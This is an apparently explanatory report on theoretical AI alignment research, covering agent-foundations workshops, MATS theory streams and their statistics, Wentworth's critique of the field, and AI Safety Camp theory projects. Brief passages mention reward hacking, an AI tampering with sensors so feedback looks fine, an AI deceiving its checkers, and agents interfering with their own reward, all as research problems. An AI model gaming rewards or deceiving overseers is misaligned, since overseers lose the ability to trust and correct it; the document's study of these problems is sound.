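Logical decision theorists also take one box, for a different reason. If the predictor worked by running a copy of the agent's program, the agent and the copy must give the same answer, so the agent should choose as if it were deciding the program's output everywhere it runs. This matters for software agents because other parties can copy them and read their code.

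The logical approach raises the problem of logical counterfactuals, another item on the list. To compare its options, the agent has to work out what would follow if its program returned "two boxes". But if the program actually returns "one box", the supposition contradicts a mathematical truth, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. The theory needs a way to determine which consequences are reasonable. Garrabrant's conjecture about proof length was one attempt to provide this, but Sam Eisenstat refuted it after a MIRI workshop in 2015.

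Participants in 2025 paid nothing to attend and received lunch and dinner, but the organisers had no money to cover their travel or accommodation. These costs were an obstacle for theorists without a salary, such as those who had just lost their jobs at MIRI. One commenter who might not be able to come asked whether anyone would record the sessions.

### Other small workshops

Some organisers took alignment problems to scientists in other fields. The 2023 conference on artificial life, a field that studies living systems by building and simulating them, included a workshop on AI alignment. Wentworth spoke there about why alignment depends on questions about agency that biologists and systems theorists already ask. According to PIBBSS's *AI would be a lot less alarming if we understood agents*, the aim was to "nerd-snipe" those researchers, or show them a problem too interesting to leave alone.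 PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings people from other sciences into AI safety, later hosted a similar talk by Wentworth online.

In the 2023 dialogue, one participant knew of no good introduction explaining to academics why basic research on agency might reduce the risks from AI. A commenter, apparently Wentworth, replied that the talk was roughly what was wanted, but that probably nobody had recorded it and the slides made little sense on their own.

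PIBBSS also held an online symposium in September 2023, where its fellows presented their work. Some spoke about how agency and goal-directed behaviour arise in nature, and others about interpretability or about interactions among many AI systems. After each block of talks, the audience could join a separate video room with any of the speakers. This format lets people in different places have some of the conversations they would have at an in-person event, without paying to travel.

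Mathematics institutes have begun to hold workshops on neighbouring subjects. The American Institute of Mathematics invited applications for *Mathematical foundations for AI agents in complex environments*, a workshop in Pasadena from 28 September to 2 October 2026, supported by the US National Science Foundation. The organisers, Eric Mazumdar and Adam Wierman, wanted to study agents in changing environments because developers mostly train and test models on fixed benchmarks. They named misalignment as one result of this, but the workshop was about AI agents in general.

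### What size changes

The Carnegie Mellon meeting is small enough for everyone to find out what everyone else is working on. With 35 participants over five days, each person could speak privately with all the others by meeting seven a day. At ILIAD this would take 24 conversations a day with 120 participants, or 40 with 200, so each person meets only a sample of the others, though the sample includes people from research strands they would never otherwise encounter.

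MIRI's 2013 workshops, which had 8 to 13 people each, show that a small group can do new mathematics during a workshop. Smaller groups did not always do better, since the smallest group made less progress per day than the April group.

The Agent Foundations meetings are also about three times as big as those workshops. The 2025 meeting had talks, breakout sessions and up to 17 topics in five days, so a participant could hardly have spent several days on a single problem unless a breakout group skipped the rest of the programme. ILIAD contains smaller meetings. If its 120 participants in 2024 had divided evenly among the five tracks, each track would have had 24 people, fewer than the number planned for each Carnegie Mellon meeting.

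The two therefore differ less than the attendance figures suggest, and mainly in what participants have in common. A speaker at Carnegie Mellon can assume that everyone in the room knows Newcomb's problem, while a speaker on the same subject at ILIAD may have to explain it first. The ILIAD speaker may also get a question from a physicist that a decision theorist might not think to ask. Participants' public comments provide little evidence about this difference, since the person who praised the 2023 conference as great did not explain why.

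### Six weeks in Sydney

The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute, at the University of Sydney, ran a programme on the mathematics of AI safety from 3 November to 12 December 2025. Murfet organised it with Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson. In the institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, they wrote that many mathematicians want to contribute but have no clear way into the subject. Their main aim was to work out guiding questions for these mathematicians, in consultation with experts on AI development.

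The institute lists about 30 sessions. There were probably more, since the list includes a third lecture on reflective oracles but no first or second. Five of the listed sessions were in the first two weeks, compared with 12 in the last week, so participants had a lot of unscheduled time early on.

The early lectures covered ideal theories of prediction and action. Cole Wyeth of the University of Waterloo lectured on Solomonoff induction, which predicts a sequence by considering every program that could have produced the data so far. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2^−n, so simpler explanations count for more. Marcus Hutter then presented AIXI, an agent that uses such predictions to choose its actions. Hutter's measure of intelligence adds up an agent's expected reward in every computable environment, again giving simpler ones more weight, and AIXI achieves the highest possible score.

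No computer can run AIXI exactly, and AIXI considers only computable environments, so it cannot represent a world that contains another agent like itself. Reflective oracles, the subject of Wyeth's later lecture, are a tool from MIRI for dealing with this problem.

Kosoy gave seven talks between 18 November and 12 December. Several were about learners whose hypotheses are all false, which is normal because the world is too complex for any learner to model exactly. Kosoy's approach replaces a single probability with a set of possible ones and judges each action by its worst case within the set. For example, if an agent knows only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.7, a bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $1 on tails has an average value between −$0.20 and +$0.40, and the opposite bet has one between −$0.40 and +$0.20. An agent that judges by the worst case declines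 both bets, whereas an agent using a single probability of 0.55 would take the first.

On 4 December Kosoy applied a refinement of this method to Newcomb's problem, in which the agent has to regard its own actions as predictable. Kosoy proposed to handle this within reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from reward. According to the abstract, this "dissolves the confusion (or at least reduces it)". Two further talks were about goals. Standard theories define an agent's goals in terms of what it observes and does, but people want an AI system to care about the world itself and not just its own inputs. Kosoy therefore presented a framework in which reality consists of information about computable logical facts. The final talk explained how all of this work fits into the learning-theoretic agenda.

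In Sydney, a mathematician could hear all seven of these talks in order over nearly four weeks, with time between them to check the proofs and question the speaker, whereas a visitor to a five-day conference would have heard one or two.

Speakers treated singular learning theory similarly. Edmund Lau of the UK's AI Security Institute presented a result about compressing data by first describing a model's parameters and then using the model to describe the data. He showed that in singular models, the number of bits needed to describe the parameters depends on the learning coefficient, which also replaces d/2 in Watanabe's complexity penalty. Ronan Hitchcock spoke about the sampling algorithms researchers use to estimate such geometric quantities for very large networks. These algorithms seem to work, but the reasons are poorly understood.

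Simon Pepin Lehalleur pointed out a deeper gap in singular learning theory, which does not in itself explain how the structure of a computation shows up in the geometry of the parameter space. Will Troiani had presented one possible approach three weeks earlier. It translates programs into a form of logic in which a mathematician can vary their code by infinitesimal amounts, as with numbers in calculus, and study the resulting geometry. This is close to what the organisers had hoped for, a precise open question that a geometer with no background in AI could start on.

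The programme also attracted prominent people from outside theoretical alignment. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke on interpretability, and Beba Cibralic, a researcher at the think tank RAND, answered questions about AI policy. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser lectured on how interactive proofs could help people verify the output of language models, and the statistician Peter Bartlett explained why training can work better with steps large enough to make it unstable. Goldwasser spoke in a dean's lecture series and Bartlett in a special seminar of the institute, so they may have come as much because of the university as because of the programme. This is an advantage of having a mathematics institute as host, since it already has rooms, a seminar series and a reputation among the people whom alignment organisations find hard to reach.

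The format suits people who can be away for six weeks, or who already live in Sydney. The institute put several talks on YouTube, including Hutter's and Bartlett's, so others can see part of the programme. The institute lists the speakers but not the audience, so it is unclear how many mathematicians used the event to enter the field, as the organisers intended.

### Admission, location and breadth

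All the Iliad conferences select their participants. After the first round in 2024, the organisers told a rejected applicant that they had received "many more applications than we have spots". A student in Pittsburgh who asked about the 2026 Agent Foundations meeting was told that anyone could apply, but space was limited.

The organisers don't explain in either announcement how they choose participants. This matters more than it would in an ordinary academic discipline because many people in the field work alone, and a rejected applicant may have no department or other conference to turn to. Organisers who know the field well may also favour people they have already met. The larger size planned for AENEID would ease the shortage of places but would not make the selection criteria clearer.

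All three ILIAD conferences were planned for the same venue in Berkeley. Many of the field's researchers and funders are in the area, so some people have a short trip, but participants from Europe or Australia depend on financial help that the organisers cannot promise to everyone. The meetings in Pittsburgh and Sydney spread the field's events more widely, but they do not replace ILIAD for people elsewhere, because neither brings all the strands of research together in one short visit.

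Before ILIAD existed, people already disagreed about whether breadth is good for agent foundations. In the 2023 dialogue, one participant warned against researchers who become absorbed in the puzzles of agency and lose sight of AI risk. The participants therefore wanted a strong connection to alignment, and one suggested that "alignment theory" might be a better label than "agency".

Two commenters objected. One thought the field needed more people who were simply puzzled about agency, because nobody yet knows what the basic concepts are. If everyone starts from the same few alignment problems, their ideas will resemble one another, and they may miss surprising facts about agents. This commenter argued that Shannon, Darwin and Faraday all explored without a fixed goal before arriving at their theories. The other commenter compared agent foundations to climate science. Most climate scientists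 chose their field to limit the harm from climate change, but their daily work is to understand the climate, and a climate journal would not reject a paper for lacking an obvious use.

The climate comparison persuasively describes how basic science works, but it assumes there is enough time for basic science. Climate science also has thousands of researchers, so it can make progress even if many of them do work that never becomes useful. A field with a few dozen people at its specialist conference has less room for such work, and MIRI had just cut its team because its leaders no longer expected the work to produce useful results in time.

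The objection would apply more strongly to ILIAD if this broad conference were the only meeting. Since at least 2025, researchers who study agency have also had their own week-long meeting each spring. ILIAD offers travel support to people who need it, but the spring meeting, the only one devoted to agency, did not, judging by its 2025 terms.

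## How do the theory streams in MATS work, and do they keep people in theory?

MATS gives newcomers a research problem, an income and a mentor for about ten weeks, whereas a week at ILIAD or Carnegie Mellon helps people who already have a problem to work on and an income. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative ran MATS in 2022 under the name ML Alignment Theory Scholars. By autumn 2026 it was much larger and had seven tracks, including one for theory.

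### From application to extension

Applicants first fill in a general form and choose tracks. Those who progress can then apply to as many individual streams as they like, a step MATS compares to applying to PhD supervisors. A stream may require an interview, a work test or a writing sample before making an offer. Applicants may not use a language model to write any part of their application unless a particular test allows it.

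In the early cohorts, mentors selected applicants mostly through tests they set themselves. In its call for winter 2022, MATS warned that the questions could be hard and advised that one strong application might be better than several moderate ones. Nate Soares and Vivek Hebbar, who ran a stream together, required applicants to attempt either a set of three problems or the single task of solving alignment under some simplifying assumptions. A year later, another mentor, David Dalrymple, asked applicants for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system (one that combines smooth change, sudden jumps and randomness) and why they chose it.

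MATS defended the difficulty of its selection process by saying that mentors' time was scarce and that it would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one. In summer 2023, one mentor found nobody good enough and took no fellows. According to MATS (2026), the summer 2026 cohort was the first with a central review of applications, whereas each stream had previously reviewed its own.

The main phase is full-time and takes place in Berkeley or London. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also see a research manager, who helps with planning and obstacles. Fellows write a research plan halfway through and present their work at the end. They can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which about 80% of applicants in recent cohorts received.

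The extension is especially important for theory fellows. MATS expects theoretical results to take longer than experimental ones, and many fellows to keep refining theirs after the programme. In winter 2023–24, getting the extension depended partly on a grade for the halfway plan and on whether the fellow had won outside funding. So within a few weeks of starting, a theorist with an unfinished proof had to convince a grantmaker that it was promising.

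### Kosoy's learning-theoretic stream

Vanessa Kosoy mentored fellows in the winter 2022 and winter 2023–24 cohorts, joining the second only at the last moment because of logistical problems. In *Agent Foundations*, its description of the stream, MATS asks for people who have already proved difficult original theorems, turned a vague idea into a precise problem, and searched the literature to fill gaps in their own knowledge. They should also know the theory of computation, probability, general topology and functional analysis. These criteria fit a working research mathematician better than a student looking for a first project.

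Applicants also had to solve a set of mathematical problems. One person who looked at the second cohort's questions could see how to answer the first and third with tedious proofs that would teach little, but had no method for the second. After applications closed, they asked Kosoy what skills the questions were meant to test. A problem that doesn't hint at a method is at least closer to research than an ordinary exam question.

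Supervision was light, and fellows had to make most of their progress alone. Kosoy held a one-hour group video call each week, usually answered written questions within a day or two, and gave detailed comments on drafts.

In a typical project, a fellow took an idea that existed only as a sketch and wrote a fuller or more rigorous account for the Alignment Forum, sometimes proving basic results that later work would need. In a 2025 announcement, Kosoy linked to five such projects by MATS fellows as examples of the expected difficulty. Kosoy had earlier pointed to three pieces from the 2022 cohort and said that the most impressive work was still unpublished. One fellow from that cohort later took a long-term position working on the agenda.

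One of the mathematical topics that Kosoy proposed in 2025 was the "learnability of credal set decision rules". Kosoy's approach replaces a single probability with a set of possible ones, called a credal set. A decision rule, such as judging by the worst case, specifies how to act on that set. A rule is learnable, roughly, if an agent that follows it eventually does almost as well as one that knew from the start which set was correct. The task is to find out which rules are learnable.

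Another topic was selection theorems, which show that any agent that performs well enough must have a certain internal structure. Such a theorem would apply even to agents that nobody has built yet, so researchers could use it to work out what to look for inside a capable system.

Kosoy's stream also directed applicants to a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism, the theory behind this worst-case approach, so they could read the objections before committing. The posts show that a short fellowship can get mathematicians contributing to an agenda that few others work on. They are weaker evidence that the results are important, since Kosoy both supervised the work and chose which pieces to recommend.

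### Demski's stream and its neighbours

Abram Demski's formula for fit multiplies philosophical skill by mathematical skill, so it favours balanced applicants. If each is scored out of ten, someone with two sixes gets 36, while someone with a nine and a three gets 27. The MATS page *Abram Demski* lists two essentials: the ability to read and write proofs, and some fluency with probability and expected utility. Demski also prefers applicants who know updateless decision theory, and cares less about whether they know logical induction.

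Updateless decision theory is directly relevant to Demski's question of trust. In one example, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks an agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Once the agent has seen tails, it gains nothing by paying. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100). An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before the toss, so it pays.

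An ordinary agent refuses to pay after seeing tails, but before the toss it would have wanted to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. It cannot trust its later judgement, even though it will make no mistake in its reasoning. This problem of self-trust is separate from Löb's theorem and arises even for agents that never try to prove anything.

Each of Demski's fellows has a one-hour individual meeting and a two-hour group meeting every week. Over ten weeks that is 30 hours, three times as much as Kosoy's weekly calls would provide. Outside collaborators may attend the group meeting, so newcomers can meet theorists who have no connection with MATS. Demski and the fellow aim to settle on a topic by the second week, which leaves about eight weeks for research.

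If the research goes well, Demski expects it to yield advice for engineers who build systems such as language models. Demski also tries to guess that advice now, in order to suggest experiments on current systems. This second line of work is more speculative but could be useful sooner.

The other seven groups in the autumn 2026 theory track cover a wide range:

- The Alignment Research Center looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks produce their behaviour.
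- A deep learning group builds simplified models of phenomena such as reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its developers wanted.
- Paul Riechers and Adam Shai extend their work on how networks represent states of belief.
- A group on proof systems studies when an AI can prove that its output is correct, and often pairs a theorem with an experiment.
- A group on multi-agent intelligence wants a theory of agents that model, threaten or merge with one another.
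- A philosophical stream asks what would give an AI system moral status.
- Another group tries to make AI systems better at conceptual questions whose answers are hard to check.

Of the eight theory streams, only Demski's and the multi-agent one are close to MIRI's old programme, and none is devoted to the learning-theoretic agenda. The streams share a preference for mathematical or philosophical argument, so a fellow can stay in "theory" at MATS without doing agent foundations.

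Streams also differ in how much contact fellows have with other researchers. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center work in its Berkeley office and typically spend about a quarter of their time collaborating or learning about colleagues' research. The philosopher who supervises the moral-status projects meets fellows online for an hour a week. Both groups belong to the wider MATS cohort, but only the fellows at the Alignment Research Center also join a team of theorists.

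### How many people chose theory in summer 2026?

MATS's description of the summer 2026 programme gives only the overall size, 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The breakdown by track comes from *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned MATS analysis of the programme's application data.

| Stage | Chose theory | Chose empirical | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 687 | 1,683 | 2,203 |
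| Passed the first screen | 600 | 1,592 | 1,991 |
| Reached the stream stage | 229 | 638 | 804 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 75 | 147 | 189 |
| Received an offer | 36 | 107 | 126 |

Applicants could choose several tracks, so the columns overlap. Of the 126 people with offers, 107 had expressed interest in the empirical track and 36 in theory, so at least 17 had chosen both and at most 19 had chosen theory but not empirical work. Some of the 36 may have joined an empirical stream.

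People who chose theory made up 31% of applicants and 29% of those with offers, so the process as a whole barely reduced their share. Theory applicants did better than empirical ones at only one of the four steps, where streams ranked 33% of the theory applicants who reached them, against 23% of the empirical ones. They did worse at the other three, so the figures don't support the anonymous author's conclusion that theory applicants did better at most stages.

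At the last step, all 63 people whom a stream had ranked but who got no offer went on the waiting list, and 39 of them had chosen theory. Some of these 39 may have been waiting for an empirical stream, but the shortage was probably more of places than of acceptable candidates.

The scoring may also have put some mathematicians at a disadvantage if they applied to both tracks. A language model graded applications against set criteria. For the empirical track, mathematics counted for a fifth of the technical score, which made up 35% of the total, so mathematical skill contributed only 7% of an applicant's empirical score. That weighting is reasonable for choosing experimenters, but it makes the score a poor measure of whether someone can prove theorems.

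### Theory's share since the first cohorts

MATS has reported the shares of its largest research areas, which do not include theory, so any trend in theory has to be inferred from other figures. In the winter 2022 call, 4 of the 17 mentors, Kosoy, Soares, Hebbar and John Wentworth, worked on agent foundations or closely related questions. Only Wentworth and Hebbar returned in summer 2023. About a third of the summer cohort's final projects were evaluations or demonstrations of what AI systems can do, and a fifth were interpretability, the study of how networks work internally.

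Kosoy returned as a mentor in winter 2023–24, but Wentworth and Hebbar did not. The new mentors included Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland, a co-founder of the singular learning theory group Timaeus. In the comments on *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, a MATS organiser called this cohort the programme's most empirical. Interpretability made up 44% of the research, evaluations and demonstrations 18%, and oversight and control 17%.

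That left 21%, or about 13 of the 63 fellows, for theory and all other subjects combined. The number working on theory could have been higher if MATS counted some work on singular learning theory as interpretability. For summer 2024, the organisers planned to cut interpretability to 35% and raise oversight and control to 27%, with evaluations at 17%, which again adds up to 79%. MATS was thus moving effort from one kind of mostly empirical work to another. It was also adding governance mentors, who would take up part of the remaining 21%.

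MATS changed its name as its research changed. In 2022 it was called ML Alignment Theory Scholars. By its 2023 retrospective it had become ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, which made theory one subject alongside alignment. In 2026 the initials stood for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security.

Theory was a minority interest at MATS in both winter 2023–24 and summer 2026, although the programme had been named after it. At most about 13 people joined theory streams in the earlier cohort, and at most 36, the number of offers, joined them in the later one. These upper limits cannot establish a trend, but theory may have shrunk as a share of MATS while growing in absolute terms, since the programme roughly doubled in size between the two cohorts.

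MATS also became far more competitive. It accepted about a third of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. In 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year, which creates more places for newcomers but requires more mentors. In winter 2023–24, nearly all mentors reported that taking one more fellow would slow their own projects. Such delays do more harm in theoretical research, where few people are qualified to supervise and those people also produce most of the research.

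### Wentworth's postmortem

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, published in December 2024, Wentworth (2024), by then a former MATS mentor, offered an explanation of why so few people in alignment work on what he considers the field's core problems. He compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He takes as given that most researchers choose problems because they are easy, and focuses on why they do.

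His main answer is selection. Two hypothetical graduates, Alice and Bob, enter a programme such as MATS. Alice studies how to get an AI to reveal what it knows even when it could deceive the people checking it. After a few months she correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob studies debate and produces some small but tangible results. He and his funders feel that he is making progress, so he stays. It is easier to see that Bob has results than to measure whether his work matters to human survival. When this happens across a field, most people end up on problems that yield visible output, whether or not those problems are important.

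Wentworth thinks that individuals also flinch away from hard problems. In his example, a newcomer called Carol realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors her method relies on, so that the feedback would look fine while things went wrong. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. She then justifies the switch, for example by saying that a simpler version is still useful or that future AI systems will solve the hard part. Refuting one justification does little good, because her reluctance came first and she will find another.

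He blames recruitment for much of this. He thinks most newcomers had come through university clubs for effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible) and were typically undergraduates in technical subjects with no exceptional training. He believes progress on the core problems takes roughly the technical level of a physics postdoc, though he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He had tried to train people and concluded that nothing could replace years of technical study. He therefore wants the field to recruit physicists and give them a community mostly separate from the existing one. He cited the people at the first ILIAD as examples of researchers who saw ways to approach the hard problems and kept going.

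### What the critics answered

A reply from MATS's side, in the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, disputes the post's account of recruitment. Only about 20% of the fellows in the previous four or so cohorts were undergraduates, and about half were working professionals. In the latest round, personal recommendations brought in the most applicants, followed by posts on X, introductory courses, LessWrong and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Student groups came only sixth.

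This corrects Wentworth's picture of who enters MATS, but it leaves open whether entrants know enough. In 2023 MATS put the share of postdocs at about 10% and wanted it to rise. In winter 2023–24, 10% of fellows held a doctorate. Wentworth explained in the comments that he had physicists in mind mainly because they know many mathematical tools. Researchers usually find a way into a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something from another subject, and this happens more often when they know more subjects. He thought that people could in principle learn most of this through self-study, but that lack of motivation is the most common reason they fail. By that standard, the few mentors who test for research-level mathematics, as Kosoy did, are closer to what he wants than MATS as a whole.

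A second criticism is that nobody knows which problems are the core ones. Theorists' lists of them differ, so most of the lists must be wrong in some respect. One commenter thought that sticking with a doomed approach had probably done as much harm as choosing easy problems, and cited the many research agendas from 2018 that had made little progress. If so, Alice may have been right to move to governance, and a programme should not aim to keep everyone in theory.

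Leo Gao compared interpretability to the development of AI itself. Critics had long insisted that neural networks learned only the surface of language and that real progress needed something deeper. Researchers largely ignored some of the papers that turned out to matter most, including an early one on how performance improves with scale. Gao argued that interpretability might likewise look shallow now and later prove to be the start of a real solution. Wentworth conceded that interpretability would plausibly be on course to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

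The sharpest critic called agent foundations "a castle in the clouds" because it sometimes assumes unlimited computing power or a strict boundary between an agent and its surroundings. A defender replied that mathematicians in every science study what happens at infinity, as machine-learning researchers do when they prove that a neural network can approximate any function. The defender added that theorists of agency had tried hardest to do without the boundary. This answers the complaint about method, but not another commenter's worry that theorists lack regular signs of whether their work will be useful.

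Wentworth's praise was awkward for ILIAD. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of its organisers, replied with a parody in which a physicist named John prefers dismissing other people's work to understanding it. Elsewhere, he agreed more seriously that mathematical research was neglected, but thought that attacking everyone else would make it harder to win support for theory. Adam Shai, a regular ILIAD speaker, argued that people who dislike the mainstream approach have to show they can do better, because testing ideas on real systems is also how researchers discover they are fooling themselves.

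MATS cites uncertainty as the reason for its mix of research, and describes its choice of mentors as a varied portfolio in which some bets could succeed if others fail. It gives extra weight to agendas that might change how the whole field thinks, which favours some theory. In early 2024 it also worried about having too much influence, because it was training about 60 people for a field of roughly 500 technical researchers. But since 2022 MATS has deliberately tried to expand many lines of research in parallel, and it has said that slower, more sequential work makes more sense if advanced AI is further away. Theory is often sequential, because there is little point in proving theorems about a definition that turns out to be wrong.

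The organisers also said that they could support only the available mentors, and that interpretability attracted the most interest among mentors and applicants. One critic responded that MATS chooses both groups, so its fellows' interests partly reflect its own decisions. The critic wanted more governance research, but the argument applies equally to theory.

People discussing Wentworth's post also considered the case of a doctoral student in physics who wanted to contribute but feared that MATS would lead to the kind of work Wentworth had criticised. One person advised going anyway, because a fellow can learn about many agendas, argue with their supporters and drop a useless project afterwards. Another objected that the project would use up the student's energy, and that the surroundings would push the student towards fashionable topics and the next grant application. This person would rather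 have given the student $30,000 a year to think independently.

The reply from MATS's side defended the value of mentors and peers but accepted the point about grants. It proposed longer, unconditional funding so that some fellows could explore for one or two years without a deadline every six months. Wentworth's claim about selection by visible results therefore has the broadest support of all the claims in the critique. It applies at least as much to what happens after the fellowship as to the fellowship itself.

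### Where the theory fellows went

Thomas Larsen is one of the alumni who left theory. By early 2024 Larsen was helping to award grants at the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that pays for work on risks such as those from AI. Larsen also ran a workshop for MATS fellows on how the fund makes decisions. This work still affected theorists, many of whom depended on such grants.

Others stayed for a while and then lost their employer's support. Five researchers connected with the early MATS cohorts (Hebbar, Jeremy Gillen, Peter Barnett, James Lucassen and Thomas Kwa) worked at MIRI on what a MATS organiser called "empirical agent foundations". By 2023, MATS counted MIRI among its alumni's employers and a MIRI team among the groups they had founded, a sign of the programme's early success. But the organiser wrote in 2024, in comments on the winter retrospective, that it would have been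 exciting to see this research continue at MIRI, which implies that it had ended.

Barnett turned to technical governance with Lisa Thiergart, who also went through MATS, and in 2025 helped announce MIRI's governance fellowship. MIRI's change of direction therefore led at least one person to move from theory to policy while staying at MIRI. By then, Hebbar had already mentored two MATS cohorts.

One respondent to the 2024 alumni survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, described doing "prosaic agent foundations" with MIRI's agent foundations team, which left MIRI in June 2024. Another had a postdoc in a different subject and thought about alignment in their spare time. Neither answer shows that MATS failed to interest people in theory. A list of jobs would miss the second person's thinking about alignment, so it is a poor measure of who still does theory.

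These cases suggest that jobs matter more than the programme's content in keeping people in theory, though they do not give a retention rate. Before the career fair in winter 2023–24, fellows most wanted to meet Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. The organisers said this was partly because the leading teams on most of the cohort's research topics worked at these companies. Fellows in Kosoy's stream had almost nowhere to apply except to Kosoy, whereas interpretability fellows could apply to several such teams.

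### Kosoy's own programme

Kosoy tried to create another route. The war that began in 2023 had indefinitely delayed an earlier plan for internships in Israel. In February 2025, Kosoy (2025), in *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, proposed a three-month programme from the end of May, with a stipend, weekly video calls and a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe. It would take two to four people, typically doctoral students or postdocs in mathematics or computer science. They would first have to pass a mathematical test. The best participants would become candidates for longer grants or research positions that Kosoy hoped to create.

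Interest was modest, and Kosoy asked readers what had held them back. One had put off deciding until after a course on learning theory that seemed loosely connected to the programme. Another wanted to see the list of projects before spending time on an application, and Kosoy then added examples. It isn't fair to compare this response with the 687 people who later chose the theory track at MATS, because ticking a box takes much less effort than solving mathematical problems for a single agenda. But MATS does reach many people who would never see a forum post by one researcher.

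The programme did not run because it lacked funding, though the sum needed was probably small. At the $4,800 a month that MATS fellows received in winter 2023–24, stipends for four people over three months would have come to about $58,000, excluding travel, lodging and the mentor's time. Kosoy advised anyone who still wanted to work on the agenda to apply to the PIBBSS fellowship instead.

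## What did AI Safety Camp's theory projects and online reading groups add?

AI Safety Camp takes people at an earlier stage than MATS and costs far less to run. Volunteers join a project that a research lead has proposed and work on it part-time, mostly online, for about three months. Theory has been a small part of the camp since 2018, but one theory project led to Dovetail, a remote research group in agent foundations. Online reading groups and seminars take even less of a newcomer's time, sometimes only two hours on a Sunday.

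### How the camp began and how it works

Linda Linsefors had the idea for AI Safety Camp at a conference in London in November 2017, while looking for people to do safety research with. Linsefors wanted a "multiplayer solution" that would also help others looking for collaborators, and thought of renting a venue where they could try to do research together. Volunteers planned a trial for 12 people on Gran Canaria in April 2018. When 32 applied, the organisers booked a whole hostel, accepted 25 and hosted 21.

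Agent foundations was one of the camp's four subject areas. Participants proposed the projects, formed five teams around the most popular ones, prepared online for about six weeks and then spent ten days working together in person. The camp had no teachers, and the organisers did not try to convince anyone that AI safety mattered. It cost €11,572, and MIRI, one of four donors, gave €3,223.

Experienced advisers were hard to find. Linsefors and a co-organiser reported that many senior researchers were slow to reply. If the organisers waited until teams had chosen their topics, replies might come too late, but writing earlier would mean approaching people with the wrong specialism. The present format avoids this problem because a lead who knows the topic proposes it before anyone else joins.

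The eleventh edition of AI Safety Camp ran online from January to April 2026. Applicants could choose among 27 public projects or fill in one general form for all of them. The camp expected everyone to work ten hours a week and attend weekly meetings, about 130 hours in total. A MATS fellow, by comparison, works full-time for ten weeks.

Money has been a recurring problem for AI Safety Camp. In 2023 the organisers asked for donations after freezing their own salaries. The ninth camp, in early 2024, had 130 participants in 26 projects, but the organisers warned it might be the last. They were running out of savings and thought the programme would be hard to restart once they had moved on. Five donors had offered $7,000 through the crowdfunding site Manifund, but the organisers needed another $21,000 to keep that money and run even a minimal camp the next year. They found enough support to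 continue, and Linsefors announced a tenth camp on 29 April 2024, according to LessWrong's *AI Safety Camp* page.

Readers of the appeal disagreed about whether the camp deserved the money. In the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a former participant judged that the camp had less impact and weaker projects than MATS, but estimated that MATS cost about 50 times as much. A more sceptical commenter thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for refusing, but didn't know what the reason might be.

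### What the theory teams produced

The ninth camp's projects ranged from agent foundations to copyright litigation. Theory teams appeared in many editions, and the table gives examples.

| Camp | Question | Team | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2018 | How does a learning agent behave when others predict its choices? | James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld, Joar Skalse | Conference paper, 2021 |
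| Third | How can an agent interfere with its own reward when it is partly embedded in its environment? | Three participants | Workshop paper, 2019 |
| Fourth | What does it mean for a system to be directed at a goal? | Adam Shimi, Joe Collman, Michele Campolo, Sabrina Tang | Series of forum posts |
| Sixth, 2022 | When does selection produce systems with separate modules? | Lucius Bushnaq, Avery Griffin, Callum McDougall | Four forum posts |
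| Eighth, 2023 | How can a system optimise for a goal without going to extremes? | Jeremy Gillen and five others | Forum report |
| Ninth, 2024 | How can an agent aim for a target level instead of a maximum? | Jobst Heitzig and six others | Series of forum posts |
| Ninth, 2024 | Must a system that behaves like an agent be built like one? | Alex Altair and six others | Outline of the problem, no theorem |

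The team from the first camp gave a spotlight presentation at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, more than three years after the camp. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the environment responds only to what the agent does, but this assumption fails in Newcomb's problem and others like it. The team proved that an agent that learns the average payoff of each action can settle on a policy only if every action in that policy is best when others expect the agent to follow it. Suppose a predictor puts money in whichever of two boxes the agent is less likely to open. As soon as the agent comes to favour one box, the other becomes the better choice, so the agent may never settle. Linsefors had started the camp to find people to work with, and did find them there.

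The sixth camp's team studied modularity, the division of a system into parts that interact much more internally than with one another. It reviewed biologists' theories of why modular organisms evolve, looked for a mathematical definition and listed ten experiments for others to run. Bushnaq went on to Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and spoke at the first two ILIAD conferences. An alumnus of the sixth camp, apparently Bushnaq, commented on *Funding case AI Safety Camp* that the project still influenced work at Apollo. The commenter counted five other alumni there and knew of no other formal programme that could have brought them into the field.

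The fourth camp probably mattered less to its team. Three of the four members continued the research together, but Shimi had already been working on goal-directedness. Remmelt Ellen, one of the camp's founders, thought Shimi would probably have written about as much without the camp.

At the 2023 AI Safety Camp, Gillen's team started from Jessica Taylor's idea of quantilizers. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top-scoring 1% of the actions a person might take, rather than always taking the highest-scoring one. This limits the damage if the score is wrong, because the expected harm is at most 100 times what it would be if the person had acted. The team looked for variants that account for an agent's uncertainty about its goal. Two members, Benjamin Kolb and Simon Fischer, stayed in this area the following year, when they joined Heitzig's team at the camp to work on a closely related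 question.

### Altair's question about agents

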